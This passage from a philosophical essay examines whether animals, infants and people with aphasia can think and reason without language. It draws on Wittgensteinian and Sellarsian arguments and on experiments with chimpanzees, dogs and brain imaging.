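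This would remove Davidson's question of whether the dog takes the oak for the oldest tree in sight. If "the dog thinks the cat is up the oak" only describes what the dog is doing, "oak" is the speaker's word and nothing in the dog has to correspond to it. But this answer has serious difficulty with beliefs that an animal keeps while it isn't acting on them. Suppose a noise drives the cat from the mouse hole to hide under the bed, and it returns to the hole an hour later. It seems natural to say that it came back because it still believed there was a mouse inside, and that it believed this even while it was hiding. Österman argues that Malcolm is not reducing the mental to bodily movements, since "watching" and "hunting" are already psychological descriptions. That is a fair reply to the charge of behaviourism, but it does not explain what the cat's belief was while it was under the bed.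 Malcolm's original distinction is safer, because someone can accept it and still hold that beliefs cause behaviour.

### The past and the general

Bennett was not an ordinary language philosopher, but his book *Rationality* (1964) specifies more exactly which thoughts need language. He argued that people differ from other animals in being able to think about the past and have general thoughts. In *Thoughtful Brutes* (1988), he restated the part of the argument that he still found worth considering, which is that a creature needs something like a past tense to express a belief about the past, and something like the quantifiers "all" and "some" to express a general belief.

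Bennett's example is a dog that hides from a man who looks like someone who kicked it yesterday. The kick explains why the dog now believes that the man is dangerous, but the dog needn't be thinking about the kick. The dog may also hide from everyone who looks like that. Its behaviour then fits a general rule, but it need only think, each time such a man turns up, that *this* one is dangerous, not that all such people are. Whatever the dog does, a belief about what is in front of it seems to explain the behaviour just as well as a belief about the past or about a whole class of people. He refuses to accept looks and gestures that seem reminiscent as evidence, because what people see in them depends too much on how they feel about animals.

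Bennett held that language is necessary but not sufficient for rationality, because some languages are too limited. He imagines a creature called the Describer, who quickly and accurately describes whatever is in front of him and can say nothing else. To Bennett, the Describer seems more like an elaborate thermometer than a person. He later saw the Describer as a forerunner of the chimpanzees that the psychologist David Premack trained to make sentences out of coloured plastic pieces. The chimpanzees could understand new sentences, but the sentences were always about their immediate surroundings or something for them to do at once.

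Bennett extends the argument to thoughts about other people's thoughts. Robert Seyfarth and Dorothy Cheney played recordings of one vervet monkey's alarm calls when there was no danger. After a few false alarms, the other monkeys stopped responding to that kind of call from that monkey. Bennett thinks they had learned only that those calls were no longer worth acting on, not that the monkey was a liar. A character in Dickens tells her husband that she believes that he believes that she believes they have enough money. Bennett doubts that she could have shown this through her behaviour if she had been unable to speak.

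In 1988 Bennett called it a hunch that only language can show such thoughts, and part of his discussion suggests that the hunch may be wrong. He says we would have good evidence that an animal has thoughts about thoughts if it had so many expectations about others' behaviour that we could put them in order only by crediting it with a few beliefs about what those others think and want. The same test would apply to general beliefs. Suppose a dog has learned to fear bearded men in the park, at the shops and on the stairs, and then one bearded man is kind to it. If it immediately stops fearing all of them everywhere, a single general belief may explain the change better than a separate belief about each man. Bennett could answer that the dog has merely lost a habit of reacting to beards, but that answer becomes less convincing as the changes in its behaviour become more varied.

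### Intellect and will

While the arguments so far concern particular thoughts, the British philosopher Anthony Kenny (2013), in *Myths of the Mind and Myths of the Brain*, makes language part of his account of what a mind is. He follows Aristotle in thinking that a person is an animal with certain abilities, and rejects Descartes's view that a person is a spirit attached to a body. For Kenny, the mind is a capacity to acquire abilities, not a thing such as a soul or a brain. For example, a newborn baby can't speak French but has the capacity to learn it, which a kitten lacks.

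Kenny divides the mind into intellect and will. The intellect is the capacity to acquire and use intellectual abilities, the most important of which is the mastery of language. The will is the capacity to pursue freely the goals that the intellect formulates. Animals have desires, but Kenny reserves "will" for the pursuit of goals that only language-users can formulate. A dog can want the bone under the table, but it can't want to pay off a mortgage, because it lacks the language to formulate that goal.

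It follows from these definitions that a baby has an intellect before she has a language, because she already has the capacity to learn one. Hacker places more weight on language itself. He describes the ability to learn a language as part of human nature, but holds that everything else that distinguishes people from other animals comes from having learned one. He goes through the resources of a language and says what each makes possible:

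| What a speaker has learned to use | What this makes possible | What animals can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tenses and dates | Remembering when something happened, planning, wanting food next Wednesday | Remembering where, preparing for the future, wanting food now |
| "All", "not" and "if" | Thinking about general truths, about what does not exist, and about what might have been | Thinking that particular things are so |
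| "I" and verbs such as "believe" | Reflecting on one's own feelings, beliefs and plans | Having feelings and sensations |
| Ways of giving reasons | Reflecting on reasons, deliberating, and deciding in the light of them | Pursuing goals and choosing between ways of reaching them |

The last row explains why Hacker thinks the will, like reason, depends on language. In his view, a dog that hesitates between two paths and then takes the left one has merely stopped being undecided. A woman choosing between two jobs can weigh the pay against the distance from her mother's house and decide on that basis. Hacker concludes that to have a mind is to have an intellect and a rational will, and that both result from being a language-user. He therefore says that a cat can want to catch a bird but have no mind.

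Hacker's evidence for this use of "mind" comes largely from English idioms such as "make up one's mind" and "know one's mind", which mostly concern thinking and deciding. But he points out that many languages, including German, have no exact equivalent of "mind". In *Minds, Brains, and Capacities*, Glock (2020) agrees that the mind is a set of capacities but objects to Kenny's and Hacker's tendency to equate it with the intellect. He includes emotional capacities as well, and thinks that no single feature unites everything mental. Glock seems to be right, since fear and pain are mental if anything is. On his view a cat has a mind, and we have to ask separately of each ability whether it depends on language. This does little to weaken Hacker's claims about planning and deliberating, which don't depend on what the word "mind" covers.

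### Grounds for ascribing a thought and having one

An opponent can accept that nobody would ever have grounds for saying that the dog expects its master on Wednesday, and still ask why the dog could not expect him. Perhaps the dog does expect him but never shows it. If so, the argument from expression establishes only evidential dependence, as Couto thinks Davidson's argument does. Even Wittgenstein's text may give this objection some support. The first English translation has "phenomena" of hope, but the revised translation in the bilingual *Philosophische Untersuchungen* has "manifestations", and hope might exist without its manifestations.

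Lynch (2015), in *Review of The Intellectual Powers*, complains that Hacker often appeals to what people would or wouldn't say without paying enough attention to the other reasons why a remark can sound wrong. For example, it is misleading to say that a man believes it is raining when everyone can see that he knows it is. But the remark may still be true, and sound wrong only because the speaker could have said something more informative. Similarly, "The dog believes he is coming on Wednesday" might sound absurd only because no speaker could have any reason to say it.

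Bennett considers whether he has merely described how people show their thoughts. He answers that the connection between having a thought and being able to show it must go deeper, but admits that he doesn't know what it is. Wittgenstein's followers have a more definite answer, which depends on his distinction between symptoms and criteria. In Kenny's example, a red sky at night is a symptom of good weather the next day, because people had to discover that the two go together. Sunshine and a clear sky the next day are criteria of good weather, because anyone who didn't see their relevance wouldn't know what "good weather" means. In the same way, singing a hymn from memory is a criterion for knowing it. Someone can know a hymn for years without singing it, so the singing is not the knowledge. But anyone who thought that singing it was irrelevant to whether a person knew it would not understand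 what it is to know a hymn.

Kenny argues that thought and behaviour are connected in this second way. If people had merely discovered the connection, then for all anyone knew, the lectern he was speaking from might be in agony without showing it. Wittgenstein's example of a teacher also suggests what having a thought might consist in. When she teaches a pupil to continue a series of numbers, she means him to write a particular number in the hundredth place, even if she never thought about that place. She means that number partly because she has mastered the arithmetic and taught the series in the usual way, and nothing that went through her mind during the lesson needs to have determined it.

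The reply in the dog's case is that something must make an expectation about Wednesday in particular. The wife's expectation is about Wednesday because she can count days, be surprised on Tuesday and worry on Thursday. If nothing the dog could do would depend on the difference between Tuesday and Wednesday, it is hard to see what would make a hidden state of the dog about one day and not the other. Someone who still says that the dog has such an expectation hasn't yet explained what would make this true.

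The reply is convincing as far as it goes, but it ties thoughts to abilities in general, and the argument also needs the claim that the abilities must be linguistic. Suppose an experimenter sets out seven bowls, one for each day, and a dog learns to sit beside the bowl for the day on which it expects its master. Hacker could say that the dog has acquired a fragment of language. But if he says this about every device that lets an animal express such a thought, he makes it true by definition that only language can express such thoughts. Otherwise, his claim depends on what animals turn out to be able to learn to express. His case is strongest for thoughts about dates and about what might have been, because it is difficult to imagine a way of expressing them that wouldn't amount to a language. It is weaker for thoughts about the past and for general thoughts.

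Philosophers who regard thoughts as real inner states, as Carruthers does, will still object that an inner state might be about Wednesday because of how it arose and what it tends to cause inside the animal. In practice the two sides may not be far apart, because a state with that many effects would eventually affect the animal's behaviour, and the Wittgensteinian could then accept that effect as an expression of the thought.

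### Language as an extension of action

Some followers of Wittgenstein draw a less sharp line than Hacker does. *From Deed to Word* (2019) argues that language is a further development of action, and that people therefore differ from other animals only in degree. The paper opposes the philosophers Dan Hutto and Erik Myin, who accept that human minds evolved gradually but hold that they are different in kind because they have thoughts that can be true or false. Hutto and Myin think such thoughts depend on public symbols.

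The paper relies on Wittgenstein's remarks about how children learn the word "pain". A child hurts himself and cries, and adults teach him exclamations and later sentences to use in place of the crying. At first he is learning a new way of behaving when hurt, not describing an inner state. Wittgenstein also finds the beginnings of more intellectual concepts in behaviour. He says that an ape turning an object over and inspecting it shows a primitive root of doubt.

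John Canfield described the stages in detail, using a diary he kept of how his daughter Zoe learned to talk. At first a baby and her parents act together. She reaches for something and her mother hands it to her, or her mother picks her up and her arms rise. Later she raises her arms when nobody is lifting her, as a request to be picked up. Finally she says "up" to make the same request. The first two stages also occur in chimpanzees. A mother lifts her infant's arm to groom underneath it, and one eleven-month-old came over, sat down in front of its mother with its arm raised, and was groomed.

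These observations make it easier to see how a creature without language could acquire one, which Davidson found hard to describe. They don't show that Hacker is wrong about the result, because a long series of small steps can lead to a large difference. Bennett thought the distinction between kind and degree was itself a matter of degree, but he pointed out that the distinction can still be real, just as some men are tall even though height is a matter of degree. A child who says "up" is also only requesting something here and now. At this stage she can do no more than Premack's chimpanzees, and she has yet to learn "yesterday", "all" and "if".

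*From Deed to Word* replies that animal signals already reach beyond the present. It compares a courtship call to Andrew Marvell's poem "To His Coy Mistress" and mentions small male crickets whose calls make them seem larger than they are. But a cricket's call can mislead a female without the cricket thinking about its size, just as yesterday's kick can make a dog hide without the dog thinking about yesterday. The paper's examples of deception in monkeys and apes, which include hiding food and pretending to be hurt, are more persuasive. They are also hard to reconcile with Wittgenstein's view of the dog. *Hauptli’s Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein’s Philosophical Investigations* quotes his explanation that a dog can't simulate pain because the necessary surroundings are missing. An ape that limps only when a rival is watching seems to supply some of those surroundings without language.

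## Can a creature reason if it cannot give its reasons?

A creature might have simple beliefs and still be unable to reason with them. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus described a hunting dog that reaches a place where three paths meet. It sniffs at two of them, finds no scent, and runs down the third without sniffing. Chrysippus, who denied that animals have reason, said that the dog was in effect reasoning that the prey took one of the three paths, did not take the first or the second, and so took the third. Logicians call the simplest form of this inference ("A or B; not A; so B") the disjunctive syllogism.

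*The development of reasoning by exclusion in infancy* (Feiman, Mody and Carey, 2022) describes a similar experiment that Watson and colleagues ran with real dogs in 2001. Dogs and young children searched behind three screens for an object. After finding nothing behind two of them, five-year-olds moved faster to the third, presumably because they were now sure the object was there. Dogs slowed down, as they would if each failure had weakened an association between the screens and the object.

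Some philosophers would have denied that the dogs were reasoning even if the dogs had sped up. They hold that anyone who reasons must be answerable for her conclusions, and that only speakers can be answerable in this way.

### The space of reasons

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars gave this view its vocabulary in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956). He argued that when we say someone knows something, we are placing her in the "space of reasons", where people justify what they say, rather than describing a process inside her. His example is John, who sells ties. After his shop installs electric lighting, John calls a tie green, and a friend takes him outside and shows him that it is blue. John learns to say that such a tie only *looks* green under the lamps. For Sellars, "this is green" expresses knowledge only if the speaker also knows that her saying so, in these conditions,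 is a reliable sign of something green. A light sensor that responds only to green things does not meet this condition.

Robert Brandom developed the idea in *Making It Explicit* (1994). He imagines a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as accurate as any speaker, but in Brandom's view it doesn't classify things as red, just as iron doesn't classify the weather as wet by rusting. A speaker who says "That's red" knows that the thing is therefore coloured, that it isn't green, and that if it were scarlet, that would be a good reason for calling it red. Brandom treats her assertion as a commitment that others may rely on and ask her to justify. This requires a second person, as Davidson's triangulation does. Real grey parrots are among the species that can find food by elimination, so a parrot may draw inferences about cups even if it draws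 none from the word "red".

In *Mind and World* (1994), John McDowell says that babies are born mere animals and become thinkers through their upbringing. A child who learns a language also takes on a tradition's sense of what counts as a reason for what, and this becomes second nature to her. In later essays, McDowell grants that an animal fleeing from danger is responding to a real reason to flee, but says it can't step back and ask whether the danger is a good enough reason. Because he stresses how people acquire this ability, he could allow that a woman who lost her language to a stroke might keep the ability.

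The three philosophers differ in detail, but their views support a common argument:

1. Anyone who reasons can do it well or badly, and is answerable for how she does it.
2. To be answerable, she must be able to treat something as a reason, defend it, and give it up when a challenge succeeds.
3. Only speakers can do this, because people challenge and defend claims by talking.
4. So only speakers reason.

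People can be answerable for their reasoning and still get it wrong. Ludwig describes a well-known task in which students see four cards marked E, C, 5 and 4, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They have to say which cards to turn over to check that every card with a vowel has an odd number. Many choose E and 5. The right answer is E and 4, because a vowel on the back of the 4 would break the rule. Ludwig points out that people understand the mistake when someone explains it. A follower of Sellars can say that this ability to understand a correction makes them reasoners, and that dogs lack it.

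The second premise is harder to defend. In a dialogue that Lewis Carroll published in 1895, a tortoise accepts two premises but refuses to accept the conclusion until Achilles adds a third premise, that if the first two are true, the conclusion is true. Achilles adds it, and the tortoise asks for a fourth to connect all three with the conclusion. If every inference needed a stated justification, nobody could infer anything, so even speakers must at some point move from premises to conclusion without stating a justification.

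Brandom accepts that norms must exist in what people do before anyone can state them. He imagines, for example, a community that beats anyone who enters a certain hut without showing the right kind of leaf. But if a practice can have norms that nobody has put into words, creatures without words might have norms of inference too. Brandom answers that inferences connect claims, and that there are no claims until someone asserts something. His argument therefore depends on a theory of what gives thoughts their content that anyone who believes in thought without language will reject.

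### Thinking about one's own thoughts

José Luis Bermúdez rejects that theory in *Thinking without Words* (2003), but thinks language makes a large difference to reasoning. He holds that animals and infants can have beliefs, and can draw simple inferences without the words "not" and "if". An antelope might represent lions as present at a waterhole or as absent from it, and might have learned that zebras stay away when lions are there. If it sees zebras drinking, it can conclude that the lions are absent. The antelope uses a pair of conditions that exclude each other, and has no general "not" that it could apply to any thought. Feiman and colleagues likewise note that eliminating an option requires only something incompatible with it.

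Bermúdez denies that such creatures can think about their own thoughts. His argument can be put in five steps:

1. To assess a thought, by asking whether the evidence supports it or what follows from it, a creature must be able to attend to that thought.
2. It can attend to a thought only if the thought takes some form that the creature can be aware of.
3. Nobody is aware of the sentences of an inner code like Fodor's, if there is one, so this form must be either an image of some kind or a sentence of a public language.
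4. The form must display the structure of the thought, because what follows from a thought depends on its structure, and images don't display it.
5. So only a creature with a public language can assess its own thoughts.

He also concludes that fully understanding "or" involves thinking about thoughts as true or false, because one has to see that "A or B" is true if at least one of its parts is true. On this view, an animal that finds food by elimination is using a simpler substitute for the disjunctive syllogism.

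The claim about images is plausible for ordinary pictures. A mental picture of an apple in a blue box fits the thought that the apple is in the blue box, but it also fits the thoughts that there is fruit in a box and that the blue box isn't empty, and different things follow from each. Diagrams can show more clearly what follows from what. If someone draws a circle for dogs inside a circle for mammals, and both inside a circle for furry animals, anyone can see that all the dogs are furry. But the circle stands for *all* dogs only by convention. Bermúdez could reply that a diagram with such conventions is already much like a language. But if he said this of every picture that displayed logical structure, his claim about images would become true by definition.

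Feelings are a more promising alternative, because a creature may be able to doubt something without examining its structure. Jones and Call (2024) tested this in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*. A chimpanzee chose one of two cups, and the experimenter then offered it a smaller but certain reward in place of whatever its cup contained. The chimpanzees took the smaller reward more often when they couldn't see where the food went. They also adjusted their choices when they learned what was in the other cup.

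A feeling of uncertainty would explain the first result, and Bermúdez could accept that explanation. The chimpanzee may be uneasy about the cup without thinking about its own belief. The feeling is also the same whether the chimpanzee saw nothing, saw badly or has forgotten, so it can make the chimpanzee doubt without showing what went wrong. A stronger test would require an animal to revise a belief because one particular piece of evidence for it had proved unreliable.

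### When a clue turns out to be worthless

In 2025 Hanna Schleihauf, Jan Engelmann and colleagues reported such a test in *Science*, with five experiments at the Ngamba Island Chimpanzee Sanctuary in Uganda. A conference abstract, *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), gives figures for three experiments that match the published ones. In two of them, 15 chimpanzees received a clue that food was in one of two places and chose between them, then received a clue favouring the other place and chose again. A strong clue might be seeing the food, and a weak one hearing something rattle. The chimpanzees changed their choice significantly more often when the first clue was the weaker one.

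An animal could do this just by following the stronger clue. The third experiment in the abstract, with 22 chimpanzees, was designed to require more. After a chimpanzee had chosen a box because it rattled, the experimenter took out either a stone, which would explain the rattle, or a leaf, which wouldn't. In a visual version, the chimpanzee saw what looked like food through blurry glass, and the experimenter then revealed either a screen with a picture of an apple stuck to it or a clear screen. The chimpanzees switched boxes more often after the stone and the picture than after the leaf and the clear screen (χ² = 16.27, p < .001). The effect was about equal in both versions. Neither the stone nor the leaf was the hidden food, so the chimpanzees weren't just avoiding any box that had produced something else.

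Press accounts differ on how consistent the chimpanzees were. Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* reports that they almost always made the choice a rational-choice model predicted. Nautilus' *Chimps Can Change Their Minds. Why Can’t We?* (2025) reports that they made rational choices two or three times as often as other choices, or roughly 67% to 75% of the time. Both rates are well above the 50% expected from guessing between two boxes.

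Engelmann told Scientific American that it was very hard to explain this behaviour without some notion of reflection. However, a simple calculation about food, stones and noises gives the same pattern without referring to the chimpanzee's beliefs. Suppose the food is equally likely to be in either box and always rattles, and that one box in ten also contains a stone, which rattles too. After a rattle from the first box, the chance that the food is there is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 91%. If a stone then comes out of that box, the rattle is no longer evidence of food and the chance falls back to 50%, so even a slight reason to prefer the other box should make the chimpanzee switch. If a leaf comes out instead, the chance stays at 91%.

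The chimpanzees seem to keep track of what supports what, which the dogs at the three screens did not seem to do. But they may be thinking about what made the noise, not about why they believed the food was there. *Epistemic Rationality Begins Unreflectively* describes a similar difference in people. Someone who remembers having tomatoes but finds none in the pantry stops believing she has them, without considering whether the evidence is good enough. She would be reflecting if she asked whether her memory was reliable. Likewise, the chimpanzee can take account of the stone, which undermines its evidence, without thinking of the rattle as evidence.

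Other species have done less well on a related test. *Nonverbal Rationality?* tested two-year-old children, dogs and pigs with people who indicated where a reward was by crouching, lifting something or making a sound. Some of these people were always right and others only half the time. All three groups responded to the unreliability, but not selectively. The children's results suggest that having some language isn't enough to judge a source well.

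### Reasoning by elimination

Psychologists have also used looking times, as Wynn did, to test whether infants draw inferences. In *Precursors of logical reasoning in preverbal human infants* (2018), Cesana-Arlotti, Martín and colleagues showed films to infants aged 12 and 19 months, with 24 infants in each experiment. An umbrella and a doll with identical tops appear on a stage. A screen hides them, and a cup scoops up one of them so that only its top shows. The screen then drops to reveal the umbrella, so the doll must be in the cup. The 12-month-olds looked for an average of 7.6 seconds when the cup turned out to contain an umbrella and 6.2 seconds when it contained the doll.

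To test whether the infants were only reacting to seeing an umbrella twice, the researchers made films in which the logically consistent ending showed the same object twice and the inconsistent one showed two different objects. Infants still looked longer at the inconsistent ending. When they had to work out what was in the cup, their pupils widened more than when they had seen the object go in, and they shifted their gaze to the cup on 71% of trials, compared with 50%.

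Infants can apparently use such a conclusion to understand other people. In *Infants recruit logic to learn about the social world* (2020), by Cesana-Arlotti, Kovács and Téglás, 14-month-olds watched a hand repeatedly choose a toy car over a ball. Screens then hid all but the identical tops of the two toys, and the ball came out briefly and went back. The infants looked for 10 seconds when the hand reached for the ball and 6.9 seconds when it reached for the car.

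Feiman and colleagues offer a simpler explanation of the 2018 results, which would also fit the later ones. An infant remembers an umbrella and a doll. Once she sees where the umbrella is, she matches the one object she hasn't located with the one place holding an object she hasn't identified. She can make this inference without ever considering, and then ruling out, the possibility that the umbrella is in the cup. In their own experiments, infants had to find a hidden object after seeing that one of two places was empty, or figure out which object made a machine work. Infants failed at 15 months, had fragile success at 17 months, and succeeded reliably by 20 months.

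A child who is shown that one of two cups is empty may find an object in the other just by avoiding the empty one. Mody and Carey (2016) pointed this out about the 23-month-olds who passed this test in *The Emergence of Reasoning by the Disjunctive Syllogism in Early Childhood*, and devised a harder test. An experimenter hides one sticker in cup A or B and another in C or D, then shows that A is empty. B must then have a sticker, while C and D each have an even chance. A child who only avoids A will pick B a third of the time. A child who has guessed one cup in each pair, and changes a guess only when she sees that it is wrong, will pick B half the time. Three-year-olds did better than chance, but children of two and a half did not.

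That failure may not mark a firm boundary. *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task* (Jones and Call, 2025) reviews later work by Gautam and colleagues in which children of two and a half passed. The same researchers added trials in which someone took a sticker out of cup A, so that cup B had to be empty, and children didn't reliably turn to the other pair of cups until they were five. In *Language facilitates 2.5-year-olds reasoning by the disjunctive syllogism*, children of two and a half also succeeded after being told that a cup was empty. The word "not" may give children a new way of reasoning, or the words may only have made the clue easier to remember.

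Apes find the four cups difficult too. Among the 19 apes in Jones and Call's first experiment, a five-year-old orangutan did very well when she searched for herself. She moved to the other pair on only 8% of trials if her first cup was empty, and on 89% if it held food. To check whether the successful apes had just learned to stay after a miss and switch after a find, the researchers added trials in which both pieces of food were in the same pair. The apes that had done well before still adjusted their second choice to what the first cup had held on these new trials, but they no longer did so on trials of the original kind. Jones and Call suspect that the task demands too much memory and attention, since chimpanzees pass the researchers' two-cup version. They may be right, but the orangutan's success is still weak evidence of logical reasoning.

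### What a defender of the normative argument can accept

Defenders of the normative argument can accept the results with infants and cups fairly easily, because most of them have explanations that don't involve considering and rejecting a possibility. They can accept the chimpanzee results too, since no chimpanzee asked for a reason or gave one. But their position is harder to defend here, because the chimpanzee that abandons the rattling box behaves much like John in the tie shop. Both stop trusting a sign when they learn that something else could have produced it. If only John is reasoning, the difference must be that he can say why he changed his mind and can listen to someone who disagrees. That difference is important, but it concerns what John can do after making his inference and leaves open whether the chimpanzee made one.

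Sellars himself conceded in a late paper, "Mental Events" (1981), that animals represent the world and pass from one representation to another in ways that resemble inference. A defender who follows him can plausibly claim that only speakers are *responsible* for their reasoning, but she would have to give up the conclusion that only speakers reason.

The reasons people give are also an unreliable guide to how they reached a conclusion. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson report asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Defenders can reply that the shoppers were still answerable, because someone could show them that the pairs were identical and they would have to withdraw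 their reasons. This is a good reply, but it again separates being answerable for a conclusion from the process that produced it.

A developmental version of the argument has more support. In Scientific American, Schleihauf suggests that people sharpen their beliefs through discussion. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* describes an experiment by O'Madagain and colleagues that fits this idea. Children and apes chose the larger of two rewards in boxes with windows. They then saw the rewards from another side, through lenses that could make the larger one look smaller. When the two views conflicted, apes and five-year-olds looked into the boxes from above before choosing again, but three-year-olds didn't. In another experiment, a partner pointed to the box that the subject hadn't chosen. This time both three- and five-year-olds tended to check, but the chimpanzees ignored the disagreement.

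The three-year-olds therefore reconsidered when someone disagreed with them, but did not yet reliably do so when their own evidence conflicted. Perhaps children learn to question their beliefs partly because other people question those beliefs first. The chimpanzees' indifference may not be general, however. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* reports a newer experiment in which 22 chimpanzees watched a competitor make the opposite choice. They changed their minds more often when only the competitor had seen evidence than when only they had, though the difference was barely significant (p = .043). They may have treated the competitor's choice as another clue about where the food was, without taking it as a challenge to answer.

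## Can people reason when they lose language or never acquire one?

Chimpanzees and infants must reason without words if they reason at all, but adults may do their harder reasoning in silent sentences. If this view, called vehicle dependence, is correct, adults who lose their language should also lose that harder reasoning.

### Other minds and arithmetic

Rosemary Varley, who studies acquired language disorders at University College London, has been testing this prediction for more than 25 years. In 2000, she and Michael Siegal described a man who had lost his grammar through brain damage but still understood that people can have false beliefs. They showed him a familiar container with something unexpected inside, and he recognised that a person who didn't know this would expect the usual contents. Researchers can explain such tasks without speaking. The neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko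 told Scientific American, in *You Don't Need Words to Think*, that scientists have long experience giving nonverbal instructions to infants and animals.

Perhaps this man had kept the grammar needed to report beliefs. English does this by putting one clause inside another, as in "she thinks that there are sweets in the tube", and some psychologists believe that children come to understand false beliefs by learning such sentences. In *Intact first- and second-order false belief reasoning in a patient with severely impaired grammar*, Apperly, Samson and colleagues (2006) studied PH, a patient whose difficulties with grammar extended to these clauses. PH still did almost perfectly on the usual false-belief tasks, and equally well on a nonverbal test of second-order false belief, where one person is wrong about what another person believes.

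This second result also bears on evidential dependence. Bennett doubted that the character in Dickens could have shown, without speaking, that she believed her husband believed something about her own beliefs. PH's choices were good evidence of a shorter chain of beliefs. But the researchers knew that PH was an adult who had once had normal language, and the same choices by a chimpanzee would probably convince fewer people.

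Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, tested three men with large left-hemisphere lesions and severe loss of grammar. The men could still calculate with numerals, even when a problem had brackets and the answer depended on how the parts were grouped, much as the meaning of a sentence does. Arithmetic had seemed more likely to depend on words, because children learn to count by reciting them and earlier brain scans had shown calculation activating language areas in the left hemisphere.

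These men may not be typical. Duricy, Durisko and Fiez (2025), in *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy*, note that earlier studies consistently found the worst number problems in people with global aphasia. *Evaluation of the SWAN Game-Based Approach to Re-Building Numeracy Skills in Aphasia* reports that a high proportion of people with aphasia may have substantial difficulty with numbers. But if people did arithmetic by using sentences, nobody with aphasia as severe as these men's should be able to do it, so even a few exceptions count against vehicle dependence.

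A 2024 review in *Nature* by Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, argues that every kind of thinking tested so far is possible without language. It cites people with severe aphasia who can plan, find their way around, reason about causes and judge whether events make sense. It also describes brain scans of healthy people. Researchers locate a person's language network by comparing the areas active when she reads sentences with those active when she reads lists of nonsense words, then measure activity in that network during other tasks. The review reports that the network is largely inactive during arithmetic, computer programming tasks and reasoning about other minds.

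The review included logic among these abilities, but the evidence from brain scans was weaker for logic. One earlier study of logical reasoning included no language task, so it could not show whether the areas active during reasoning were language areas. Another compared logical with linguistic inferences, but its linguistic task also activated areas that respond to mental effort in general.

### Finding rules and judging arguments

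Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought is not natural language*, set out to fill this gap. They scanned 29 healthy adults, with at least 17 doing each reasoning task, and tested two men with severe aphasia.

In their induction task, people have to discover a rule from examples. For instance, a participant sees that [5, 7] becomes [7, 5, 7] and [6, 8] becomes [8, 6, 8], and has to say what [8, 4, 2] becomes. If the rule is to copy the last number to the front, the answer is [2, 8, 4, 2]. Other rules add 2 to every number, remove repeated numbers or rotate the list by three places. In the scanner, participants worked through eight problems for each rule, learning after each one whether they were right. They then saw a diagram of the correct rule and applied it to two more lists. The researchers compared brain activity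 while people were looking for the rule with activity while they were only applying it. Both periods involve reading lists and entering numbers, so the difference should mostly reflect forming and testing hypotheses.

In the syllogism task, participants judge whether a conclusion follows from two premises. In an easy problem, the premises are that if a block is large, it is not yellow, and that the block is large. The conclusion is that it is not yellow. A hard problem has the same first premise, but the second is that the block *is* yellow, and the conclusion is that it is not large. This is also valid, but people make more mistakes with it and take longer. The two kinds of problem use almost the same words, so comparing them should isolate the extra difficulty of the deduction. Half the problems used invented words, as in "If the tep is ag…", so that participants couldn't rely on what they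 knew about real blocks.

In the matrix task, participants looked at four geometric patterns and picked the one that didn't belong. They had to work out a rule in the hard problems, while the odd pattern was obvious in the easy ones. The task requires some induction to guess the rule and some deduction to eliminate patterns that break it.

The table gives the differences in the language network's response, measured as the percentage change in the scanner's signal.

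| Comparison | Difference in response | p |
|---|---|---|
| Reading sentences, compared with nonsense words | 1.55 | < 0.0001 |
| Finding a rule, compared with applying it | 0.26 | 0.022 |
| Hard syllogisms, compared with easy ones | −0.04 | 0.71 |
| Hard matrices, compared with easy ones | 0.15 | 0.12 |

Induction had a statistically significant effect, so the claim in the paper's abstract that the network "is not engaged during logical reasoning" is a little too strong. But the effect was only about a sixth as large as that of reading sentences, and the network responded no more strongly while people were looking for rules than it did to nonsense words. Some participants may have described the rules to themselves ("it's backwards"), which could have helped them think or merely accompanied their thinking.

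The syllogism result is harder to interpret. The network responded about as strongly to both easy and hard problems as to ordinary sentences, because participants had to read the problems. Its response was no stronger when the deduction was harder, although one would expect it to be if the network were doing the deduction. A defender of vehicle dependence could still say that the network does the same amount of logical work in every problem, and that something else handles the extra difficulty.

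Induction and hard matrices did activate the multiple demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas that become active in many kinds of demanding task. Hard syllogisms activated other frontal and parietal areas instead. The brain therefore seems to have no single reasoning centre, and whether reasoning depends on language may vary with the kind of reasoning.

### The two patients

The two patients were S.A., aged 78, and G.S., aged 50. One had had a stroke, and the other an infection that damaged the same side of his brain. Both scored at or slightly above chance on several tests of grammar. Neither could reliably work out who splashed whom in "The diver splashed the dolphin", where only the grammar shows who did it because either could plausibly splash the other.

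S.A. and G.S. did the induction task on paper, with up to 14 problems for each rule, and the researchers counted a rule as solved after four correct answers in a row. S.A. solved 19 of 25 rules and G.S. solved 39 of 40. Neither differed significantly from 40 healthy people of similar age. On a standard matrix test, in which they chose the missing piece of a pattern from five options, S.A. scored 25 out of 30 and G.S. scored 26. These scores were 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations above the average for their ages, so only about 1% and 4% of people their age would do better. The men were clearly still good at reasoning, but they may have been even better before, since Kean and colleagues compared them with other people rather than with their own earlier scores.

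The men couldn't do the syllogism task because it required understanding sentences, so the evidence that people can do pure deduction without language comes mainly from the scans. Matrices require some deduction, but Kean and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need a purely deductive test without words. The language tests they describe in most detail concern grammar, so the results are clearer evidence that people can reason without sentences than that they can reason without the help of single words.

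According to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, the patients could also use gestures or sketches to communicate the rules they had found. G.S. drew one diagram for "reverse the numbers" and another for a rule that follows each number with its position in the list. This challenges Bermúdez's claim that people can examine the structure of their thoughts only through public sentences, not through images. G.S. had to try out a rule, learn that it was wrong and look for a better one, which seems to involve examining a hypothesis. His diagrams apparently showed the structure of the rules well enough for others to recognise them. Bermúdez could again reply that such diagrams are much like a language. The two men had lost the ability to use English, but they had kept at least some of the other notations they had learned.

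### How much can two patients show?

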